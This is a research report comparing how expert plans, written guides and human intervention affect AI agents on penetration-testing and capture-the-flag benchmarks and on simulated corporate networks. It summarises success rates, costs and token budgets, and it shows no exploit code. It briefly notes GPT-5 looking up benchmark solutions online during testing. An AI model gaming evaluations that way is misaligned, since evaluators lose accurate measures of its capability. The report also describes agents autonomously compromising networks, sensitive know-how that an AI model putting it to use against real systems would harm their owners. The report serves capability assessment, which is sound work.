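| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
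| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

With the expert plan, three models finished all nine steps of the first scenario. In the second, the four models that ran in every mode completed an average of 53% of the steps with the expert plan, 23% with their own plan and 33% unguided. Having the models write their own plan first had no consistent effect. They averaged less with their own plan than unguided in the second scenario, but more in the first (62% against 40%).

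The expert plan saved a lot of time and tokens in the first scenario but not in the second. These are averages for the same four models:

| Average per run | Expert plan | Own plan | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, minutes | 27 | 72 | 86 |
| Scenario 1, tokens | 159,000 | 450,000 | 738,000 |
| Scenario 2, minutes | 72 | 18 | 64 |
| Scenario 2, tokens | 459,000 | 66,000 | 390,000 |

In the second scenario, three of the four models used more tokens with the expert plan than unguided. Some runs used few tokens because they achieved so little. For example, Gemini 3 Pro used 18,500 tokens with its own plan but completed two of its 11 steps.

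Even when agents knew what to do, they often needed several tries to do it. In the first scenario, they needed four attempts to prepare the first machine because commands were badly formed and permissions were missing. In another run, a single step took nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often carrying out and checking steps that depend on each other, more than forming a plan.

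### Steps completed and goals reached

The percentages are hard to compare because agents without the expert plan wrote their own lists of steps. An agent that lists each table in the migration separately can complete more steps than one that lists "copy the tables", without getting any further. In the second scenario, the agents without the expert plan completed 23 of their 67 steps in total, while the agents with it completed 21 of 40.

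Completing the listed steps is also different from reaching the goal. In the first scenario, Opus 4.5 wrote a 20-step plan and completed 19 steps. It never obtained the administrator credentials its plan called for, but it found another route and read the protected file. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 steps (80%) in its unguided run but never reached the file. In the expert plan, reading the file is step seven and the last two steps are cleanup, so an agent could reach the goal and score only 78%.

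Counting the runs that reached the goal avoids the problem of different lists. In the first scenario, three models reached it with the expert plan, one with its own plan, and apparently none unguided. In the second, the goal of reading the file is step eight, and no agent with the expert plan completed more than six steps, so probably none of them reached it. The paper reports no success in the other two modes either.

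Every figure is also the best of several runs. A model with a score of nine out of nine finished the chain at least once, but the score doesn't show how often. Using the best run favours the mode with more variable results. If agents completed half of the steps in every run of one mode, and between a tenth and a half in another, both modes would score 50%. Mamun and colleagues found more variation in the runs without an expert plan, so using the best run probably makes the plan's advantage look smaller than it was.

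Two other differences between the modes are harder to correct for. The researchers checked the judge's decisions by hand only in the runs with an expert plan, even though they found that judges could accept weak evidence and reject good evidence. The unguided agents also didn't get background facts, such as naming conventions, that were available in the other modes. Comparing the expert plan with the agent's own plan is therefore a fairer test of the plan itself than comparing it with no guidance.

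In the first scenario, two models completed a larger share of the steps in their own plans than in the expert's. Gemini 3 Pro completed five of its own nine steps and three of the expert's nine, while DeepSeek completed two of its own ten and one of the expert's nine. Because the plans had different steps, these rates don't show that either model got further with its own plan. Errors from the service that hosted DeepSeek also interrupted its runs.

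The most reliable result is that Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could all finish the first scenario with an expert plan, while only Opus 4.5 reached the goal without one. The averages of 53%, 23% and 33% depend too much on how agents divided up the work to show how much the plan helped.

### Hints in Cybench

*Cybench*, the set of 40 security puzzles from 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because the agent's final goal is to find the flag both with and without guidance. The guidance is a series of questions, such as which file contains the weakness, and the last question is always what the flag is. *Cybench* also reports the share of all questions that the agent answers correctly.

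This extra score captures partial skill that a pass-or-fail score misses. OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus each found 10% of the flags unguided, but o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Opus 36.8%. The questions continue after a wrong answer, so an agent that gets stuck early can still get credit for later steps. In one example, GPT-4o answered the second of five questions wrongly but still found the flag.

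However, the questions did little to help these 2024 models find the flag. With guidance, four of the eight models found more flags, three found fewer and one found the same number. The average share of puzzles solved rose from 9.7% to 10.9%, or about half a puzzle out of 40. Guided agents were also allowed five steps per question, while unguided agents were allowed 15 for the whole puzzle, so guided agents had more steps on puzzles with more than three questions.

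Later models solve many more puzzles without the questions. The best unguided score in the 2024 tests was 17.5%, with one attempt per puzzle. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, later measured 46.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 73.5% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. CAISI reviewed its logs and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, too few to explain the improvement.

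Anthropic ran 35 puzzles ten times each, and Claude Mythos Preview solved them every time, a pass^10 of 100% (*claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its best models, and a perfect score leaves no room to measure whether guidance would help them.

### Written guides on harder tasks

Newer models still benefit from human guidance on tasks they often fail. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guides that experts had written for a general kind of task, such as analysing a type of scientific signal. Some guides include scripts, so they are partly plans and partly tools. The researchers ran 87 tasks with and without the guides, in 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts each. The same automatic tests scored every run, so an agent couldn't improve its score by writing a different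 list.

The guides raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by 4 to 26 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the average rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. The gain was smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), probably because models already know more about how to do that work.

Agents did worse with guides they wrote themselves than with no guide. In the three combinations where the researchers tried this, success fell by 8 to 12 points, while the human guides raised it by 18 to 25 points. Some agents never opened the guides they had written, some put effort into writing that they could have put into the task, and some confidently wrote guides that were wrong.

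The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much guides help with ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the guides made no measurable difference. In practice, an agent may also have to find the right guide. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the benefit shrank substantially when agents had to decide which guides to open, and when irrelevant guides were mixed in.

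The same pattern appeared in October 2026 with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, ran it on 83 of these tasks:

| Guide | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before starting | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Revised by an agent after test runs | 60.7% |

The last row shows that an agent can also write a good guide. An agent that writes one before starting can draw only on the model's existing knowledge, but by studying logs of failed test runs, an agent can learn some of what an expert learned by doing the job.

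### When a plan doesn't help

An agent may not follow the plan it receives. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 bug-fixing runs with four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. Agents fixed more bugs with this plan than without one, and repeating it every five steps helped further. But a poor plan was worse than none, and adding sensible phases near the start could also lower success if they didn't fit the way the model usually worked.

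The researchers measured how closely an agent followed the plan by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root. The fractions are the share of the planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and the share of all phases, planned or added, that belong to the plan. An agent that goes straight from finding the code to changing it, then stops, scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall. Agents generally followed the plan more closely in successful runs, though this may be partly because easy bugs make any plan easier to follow.

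A plan can also change what an agent does without improving the result. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which of two records the agent should look up first. On retail customer-service tasks, GPT-5.6-luna looked up one of the records first 91% of the time when the plan said to, and less than 1% of the time when the plan put the other record first. Without a plan, it looked up that record first 85% of the time. Over 1,080 complete runs with three models, the plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. Either order was acceptable, so the plans could offer little help.

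The agent also needs enough skill to carry out the plan. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 identical plans for simulated household chores. Sonnet 5 succeeded on about 95% of the tasks, while Qwen3-8B succeeded on 44% to 68%, depending on which planner wrote the plans and in what format. Qwen3-8B did better when the plans were in ordinary prose.

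How good a plan looks is a poor guide to whether it will work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared quality ratings of agents' plans with the plans' results and found a correlation of at most 0.18. With DeepSeek-V4, the highest-rated type of plan succeeded on 64% of tasks and a lower-rated type on 91%. The company with the database would therefore learn more about an engineer's plan by having the agent try it on copies of the data than by asking another expert to review it.

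## A person who steps in during the run

A person who follows the run can react to what the agent has just done, which a written plan cannot do. They can also change the agent's environment, for example by unblocking a download.

### What an intervention can supply

A person can supply five main kinds of help, and each addresses a different failure. The examples come from the database migration.

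| What the person supplies | Failure it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The agent has lost a fact or had no way to find it | The engineer says that the orders table puts the day before the month |
| A better direction | Irrelevant work or a poor plan | The engineer tells the agent to stop speeding up the old database and start copying |
| An end to a loop | Repeated attempts that can't work | The engineer stops the tenth identical export |
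| A repaired environment | Faults outside the model | The engineer opens a firewall |
| A check of the result | Unnoticed mistakes and false reports of success | The engineer compares 20 invoices with the originals |

Some of this help doesn't need a person every time. Software can end many loops, as the simple rule against repeated actions did in Wang and Huang's harness. When an engineer repairs the environment, the fix usually carries over to later runs. The other kinds of help require someone who knows the missing fact, how the work should proceed, or what a correct result looks like.

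Checks are especially valuable when a mistake produces no error message, since the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study rarely caught such mistakes themselves.

### One sub-task at a time

AutoPenBench, which Gioacchini and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, is the best-known comparison of an agent working alone with one helped by a person. In each of its 33 tasks, the agent has to find a weakness in a machine and recover a flag. Twenty-two tasks are simple exercises like those in introductory courses, and 11 use real, publicly documented weaknesses from 2014 to 2024. Both agents used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

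The unguided agent got the whole goal at once, while a person gave the assisted agent one sub-task at a time. The assisted agent worked on each sub-task alone and wrote a report when it judged the sub-task finished or reached a limit. The person read the report and chose the next sub-task.

In the published example, the person sent eight instructions, and the agent chose and ran all the commands. The person first asked the agent to identify the machine and its services. Later, the person named the user account to log in with, said that the weakness was a faulty system setting, and told the agent to keep looking. In the sixth instruction, the person told the agent that it had made a mistake and did not yet have full control of the machine, and told it to correct the error.

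The unguided agent solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%) and the assisted agent solved 21 (64%). On the simple exercises, the number rose from 6 to 13 out of 22. On the real weaknesses, it rose from 1 to 8 out of 11. The success rates that Gioacchini and colleagues give for each stage show where the unguided agent fell behind on these 11 tasks:

| Stage reached | Unguided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Found the machine | 11 | 11 |
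| Identified the vulnerable application | 6 | 11 |
| Found the weakness | 5 | 11 |
| Exploited it | 2 | 9 |
| Obtained the flag | 1 | 9 |
| Submitted the flag | 1 | 8 |

(The paper's text says that the unguided agent failed 40% of the time when it tried to exploit a weakness. The stage rates only add up to one solved task if 40% is the share that succeeded.)

The unguided agent failed almost half of the tasks because it relied on a scan's output and didn't look closely enough at the service to identify the application. The person could prevent this because, as the paper acknowledges, the comparison assumes that the person knows the vulnerabilities. In the migration, the equivalent would be an engineer who had already moved the same database; an engineer seeing it for the first time could help less.

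Even with this help, the agent failed some tasks because it knew where to look but couldn't carry out the step. In one web task, it found the right input field but kept trying a kind of attack that couldn't work there. In another, it repeated an attack designed for a different type of database instruction.

The software also cleared the assisted agent's memory after each sub-task and kept only the report, so the person's advice wasn't the only difference between the two agents. The unguided agent summarised its record before each action, but the record kept growing. Gioacchini and colleagues think the clearing helped the assisted agent keep track of its situation. They didn't test an unguided agent that divided its own work and cleared its memory in the same way, which might have closed part of the gap.

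The result also depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o did best in a comparison of models on a single easy task, solving it in all five runs. GPT-4 Turbo solved it twice, and OpenAI's o1-preview mostly refused to take part. On a harder task, GPT-4o exploited the weakness in only four of ten runs. The main results appear to come from one run per task, so individual successes may reflect luck, but a difference of 14 tasks is too large for luck to explain well.

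Later models are much better at the steps where GPT-4o needed help, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on the Equifax network showed. The gain of 43 percentage points was measured with a 2024 model and an expert helper, so a current model would probably gain less on the same tasks.

### Seventeen new challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models at a 24-hour competition on a university campus. The researchers, from William & Mary and IBM, recruited 41 of the 95 competitors. The event's 17 challenges were written for it, so neither people nor models could have seen the solutions beforehand. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

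The 41 participants could use a chat assistant with three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. Tang and colleagues also ran the same models without human help in four harnesses, which made 12 agent configurations. The harnesses were Claude Code, a commercial security agent and two from research on security puzzles. The table gives the number of challenges each configuration solved.

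| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best configuration solved 12 of the 17 challenges for about $95 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 points, which would have been third. The two research harnesses did worse, partly because their tools were restrictive. One had a network tool that couldn't maintain an ongoing exchange with a website, so its agent failed every web challenge.

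Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time ($3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5). Solving 12 challenges is therefore closer to a pass@3 of 71% than to a single-run success rate.

The commercial agent also has a mode that lets people watch its work and intervene. At the researchers' request, its developers used this mode on the five challenges the agent had failed to solve alone. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have put the agent in first place. The extra 800 points must have come from one easy and one medium challenge, since no other pair adds up to that total.

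One of the two was a program that opened a window and revealed the flag when someone entered the right password. The agent tried to run the program, but its machine had no display. It spent the rest of its budget trying to fix this. With help from a person experienced in this kind of analysis, the run went differently:

- The person told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to study its code instead. This ended the loop and gave the agent a better direction.
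- The person supplied a dictionary file that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading. This repaired the environment.
- After checking that the agent's account of the decryption was right, the person prompted it to read more of the code. The agent then found thousands of calls to a random-number generator, which it had to reproduce to recover the flag.

The person's help was brief, and the agent still did most of the analysis. The first two interventions dealt with problems that an engineer could have prevented by providing a display and the file. The third is harder to replace because someone had to notice that the agent had understood one part correctly but was missing another.

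Tang and colleagues didn't include a control group in which the agent retried the same five challenges without help, so some of the improvement could have come from trying again. The same agent can fail one run and succeed in the next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study that ran the same scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates between 25% and 85%.

If the agent had a 20% chance of solving each of the five challenges on any one attempt, it would fail a given challenge three times in a row about half of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so its earlier failures wouldn't be surprising. One more attempt at all five would solve at least two 26% of the time. Extra attempts are a less convincing explanation for the worked case, because the firewall and the missing display would still have been there. But that is one challenge, and developers who know their own agent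 well may be unusually good at helping it.

### People who passed messages

Most human teams did worse than the best agents, even though participants could use the same models. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from 38 participants to find out why, and concluded that poor prompts and missing context were often the main obstacle.

Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to use the assistant by trial and error, and about 60% expected to work with it to refine its answers. During the competition, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They had also said they wanted to understand commands before running them, but the median time between a suggestion and the participant's reply with the output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions.

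The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and concluded that many participants only passed commands and results between the model and the computer, without judging whether the approach made sense. On hard challenges, participants with little security knowledge followed the assistant into the same dead ends that the unguided agents reached.

Participants with more experience using AI for security challenges used recognised prompting strategies more often (66% compared with 23%) and succeeded in more of their tasks (62% compared with 27%). AI errors were less common in experts' logs (17%) than in those of people with little or no experience (42%). Novices' logs contained 91% of the errors in which the model refused to help. Many participants blamed the models for these problems, but some refusals followed badly worded requests, such as one that simply asked for a person's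 social security number.

Some of the lowest-scoring teams repeatedly sent the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked only 13% of the time. They stayed in the same conversation, so the model's earlier wrong answers were still in its context, and Sinha and colleagues' addition experiment suggests that such answers make further errors more likely. Starting a new conversation would have been much closer to a real second attempt.

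More successful players gave the assistant observations it didn't have. For example, one high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Another participant came second among those with no security experience by asking the assistant questions about the subject and using the answers to give it better tasks. Novices could therefore contribute if they used the assistant to learn.

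Poor prompting can't explain the whole difference between the teams and the agents. The autonomous agents could run commands directly, and the better ones could install whatever tools they needed. They also had up to three attempts at every challenge, while people had to divide 24 hours among them. People with more AI experience may also have been better at the puzzles for other reasons. A fairer comparison would give novices and experts the same agent and tools, so that only their instructions differed.

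### RAND's paired studies

Two studies by the research organisation RAND gave very different results on the same challenges within a year. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI. The challenges included three complete chains of attack steps.

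Access to AI made little clear difference to how many people completed a chain. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. With AI, completion of the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

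The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect of AI. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain, the margin of error on that difference could have been about 16 percentage points in either direction. Dividing people by skill level makes the margin larger. The trial is better evidence that chatbots didn't let novices complete difficult attacks than that chatbots gave no help at all.

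Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than the ability to carry out every later step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, people had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

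Solving every challenge once shows capability more than reliability. At least one run also wasn't a fresh attempt, because the agent saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target machine.

### Better models or no go-between

Between RAND's two studies, the models improved and the agent took over the work of running commands. The pair covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate these changes:

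| Who runs the commands | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| A person using a chatbot | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested |
| An agent | Not tested | Every challenge solved |

Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would show how much of the change came from removing the person, and giving people a 2026 chatbot would show how much came from the newer models. If people still failed with the newer chatbot, the more likely obstacle would be having a person relay between the model and the challenge.

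Results on other challenges suggest that having a person relay commands held the 2025 models back. GPT-5, which was available in RAND's trial, solved 67% of the 104 web challenges by itself in Codex. Opus 4.1, which was also in the trial, solved 8 of the 17 new challenges in Tang and colleagues' competition using Claude Code. These challenges may have been easier than RAND's harder chains, but the models could do much of this work on their own.

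In Claude Code, replacing Haiku 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 raised the number of solved challenges from 3 to 11. No harness solved more than 3 with Haiku 3.5. Removing the person from the run therefore seems to help mainly when the model is good enough to choose the next step itself.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compares another pair of systems that differ in too many ways to show what caused the difference in results. In the older system, which used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, a person ran every command but wasn't allowed to choose actions or correct the model. That system solved one of three practice machines and completed about half of the sub-tasks on the other two. A newer autonomous system with Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three. The systems differed in model, harness, memory and degree of autonomy, and Lovelace and colleagues don't attribute the improvement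 to any one of these.

Their failure analysis is more useful for deciding what a helper should supply. Giving each system a store of its earlier findings didn't improve its results, and nearly tripled the older system's thinking time per cycle. In the older system's failed runs that the researchers could review, the model usually had evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific idea to test. A helper might have improved these runs by suggesting what the findings meant, but probably not by only repeating them.

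A person who only relays commands is therefore very different from one who steps in when the agent needs help. The 2025 competition that Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* included both, as well as unguided agents, on the same 16 challenges:

| Who did what | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ran the tools and prompted the model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
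| The agent worked alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| The agent worked and people stepped in selectively | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The order fits the idea that relaying commands wastes a model's ability and occasional help adds to it. But only five teams used agents, and since teams chose how to work, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to build agents. The table also leaves out teams that solved nothing.

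Selective help didn't improve results on every type of challenge. The three teams that combined an agent with human help solved an average of 44% of the reverse-engineering challenges, while the two unguided agents solved none. On web challenges, the unguided agents did better, at 50% compared with 33%. The reverse-engineering result is a little more believable because human teams also did better than agents in that category in Tang and colleagues' study.

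### When direction helps

The percentage-point gain from human help depends partly on how often the agent fails alone. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and a person rescues a share r of its failures without spoiling any successes, the combined success rate is

p + (1 − p) × r

In AutoPenBench, the person rescued 14 of 26 failures, or about 54%. In the live competition, the developers rescued two of five, or 40%. The gains were 43 and 12 percentage points, respectively, which makes the developers' help look much less useful than it was. Five failures are too few to tell whether the share that people could rescue had fallen at all.

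If r stayed at 50%, help would add 40 points for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and five points for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The person's time would also be harder to justify with the second agent, because they would watch nine successful runs for every one that needed help. Unless a failure would have serious consequences, it makes more sense to bring in a person for that agent only when a run shows signs of trouble.

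The agent could ask for help, but current agents may not do this often enough. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, tests two kinds of help. In one, an expert takes over when the agent makes a serious mistake, and in the other, the agent can request assistance. The paper reports that agents rarely asked for help when they were uncertain. A person or a monitoring program therefore has to notice the problem.

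A long run can be a warning sign. Successful runs in Bouchari and colleagues' tests took about 11 steps on average, so a person who checked any run that passed 20 steps would probably catch many failures with more than half of the 50 allowed steps left. The right threshold would differ for other work, and a run may be long only because the task is hard.

A person sometimes has to step in earlier, whether or not the agent seems to be in trouble. In the migration, an engineer should check the copied data before the agent switches the website over, because corrupted orders are much harder to repair once customers are using the new database. Neither AutoPenBench nor the competition study varied when people stepped in, so they don't show how much a few minutes' delay would matter.

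The helper also needs to know something useful that the agent doesn't. The successful helpers in AutoPenBench and the competition knew the relevant weaknesses or had experience with the type of problem. Novices in the competition often failed to recognise a bad line of attack. A person who knows less about the work than the agent may help more by restarting a stuck process, supplying local facts and checking the result than by choosing the agent's next step.

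Stronger agents no longer need expert direction for some tasks. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real case in which vague prompts were often enough because the agent worked out the steps. On harder work, a specialist may still be able to correct an agent's mistakes. The late-2026 agents in the physics tests, for example, still had weak expert intuition and their reasoning wasn't rigorous. Human help has therefore become less necessary for well-known technical steps than for judgements that the agent still often gets wrong.

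## Long attack simulations and a live network

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. Both models reached the goal in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every attempt.

### A network with no planned route

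The cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and protective software runs on the network's computers.

The agent started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. It received no plan or hints. AISI hadn't planted a route to the goal, so the agent had to find one the builders didn't know about. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

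| Result | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

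Twelve successes in twelve runs is much more consistent than the best result on an easier AISI range in May, which was six out of ten. But twelve runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable enough for high-stakes work. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would succeed 12 times in a row about 54% of the time, and even a true rate of 74% would be statistically compatible with the result.

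Zero Energy is strong evidence that a better model can make human direction unnecessary on a long task, since changing the model raised the success rate from zero to 100%. It is weaker evidence about how much help would still add. AISI expects that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, but help could only reduce the two Astra models' time and cost. Helping GPT-5.6 Sol would be a more informative test because its success rate had room to improve.

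A setup error also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login, but they skipped part of the attack chain that AISI intended to test. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately in the next version.

### Thirty-two planned steps

AISI's earlier ranges were weakly defended and had planned attack routes. The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, is a 32-step, 20-hour range with about 20 machines in four sections. The steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI gives each agent up to 100 million tokens.

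Because the route is fixed, AISI can count the steps each run completes. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in April, completed 16. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The step counts suggest that Mythos Preview failed more by getting stuck at particularly hard points than by making mistakes at random. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. If it had run the same risk at every step, its 3 completions in 10 attempts would imply a success rate of 96.3% per step, and its failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. AISI cautions that progress curves alone can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

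A company with a similar agent might therefore get more from helping it at one difficult step than from supervising the whole run, although the step counts don't show what kind of help the agent would need.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

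### What more tokens buy

An agent can fail a long task just because its token budget runs out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a 50 million token limit would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded.

On AISI's shorter security tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that, for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

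An agent also needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. In both AISI's security tasks and METR's software tasks, the relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The pattern holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that long tasks use more tokens at least partly because they require more work.

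A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes an agent's time horizon look shorter. For the best models in AISI's analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

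Evaluators can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. This model could make 25 short attempts with the tokens needed for one long attempt. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time.

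In that case, the short attempts are better only if the failures are random and someone can recognise the successful run. They also achieve little on tasks that can't be completed in a short run. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would probably all fail, while a single attempt with 100 million might succeed.

Extra tokens also help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that AISI included for comparison, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In the database migration, more tokens would help an agent repair failed exports but wouldn't help much with swapped dates that no test could reveal.

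Beyond a certain point, a larger budget raises the cost of each success. AISI's partner Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that can no longer succeed.

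### Ten professionals on a university network

Agents have also worked on a network that thousands of people use. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten security professionals with several agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Nobody had planted weaknesses, and the university fixed the ones found in the study.

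The professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. They and the agents started with ordinary student accounts and identical machines. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, but didn't direct their work.

The best agent used ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among any number of helper agents and writes specific instructions for each. A separate module tries to reproduce every finding before it is submitted. To run for many hours, ARTEMIS works in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing its context between them. It ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

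The scoring rewarded technical difficulty as well as severity:

score for an exploited weakness = detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty + severity

score for a weakness only confirmed = detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty + severity

A critical weakness earned 8 points for severity, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational finding 1. For example, a medium weakness rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation earns 12 points if the participant exploits it and 6 if they only confirm that it exists.

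ARTEMIS came second overall with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. It submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid (82%). Ranked only by number of valid findings, it would have come third, since two professionals had 13 each. Its lead over the next professional, who scored 90, was small enough that a different weighting could have reversed it.

The agents made many more false reports than the professionals did. The published results add up to 14 invalid submissions out of 41 for the agents, compared with 2 out of 71 for the professionals. The formula doesn't penalize invalid findings, so the ranking leaves out the time staff would spend checking them. A company that used such an agent would still need someone who could tell real weaknesses from false ones.

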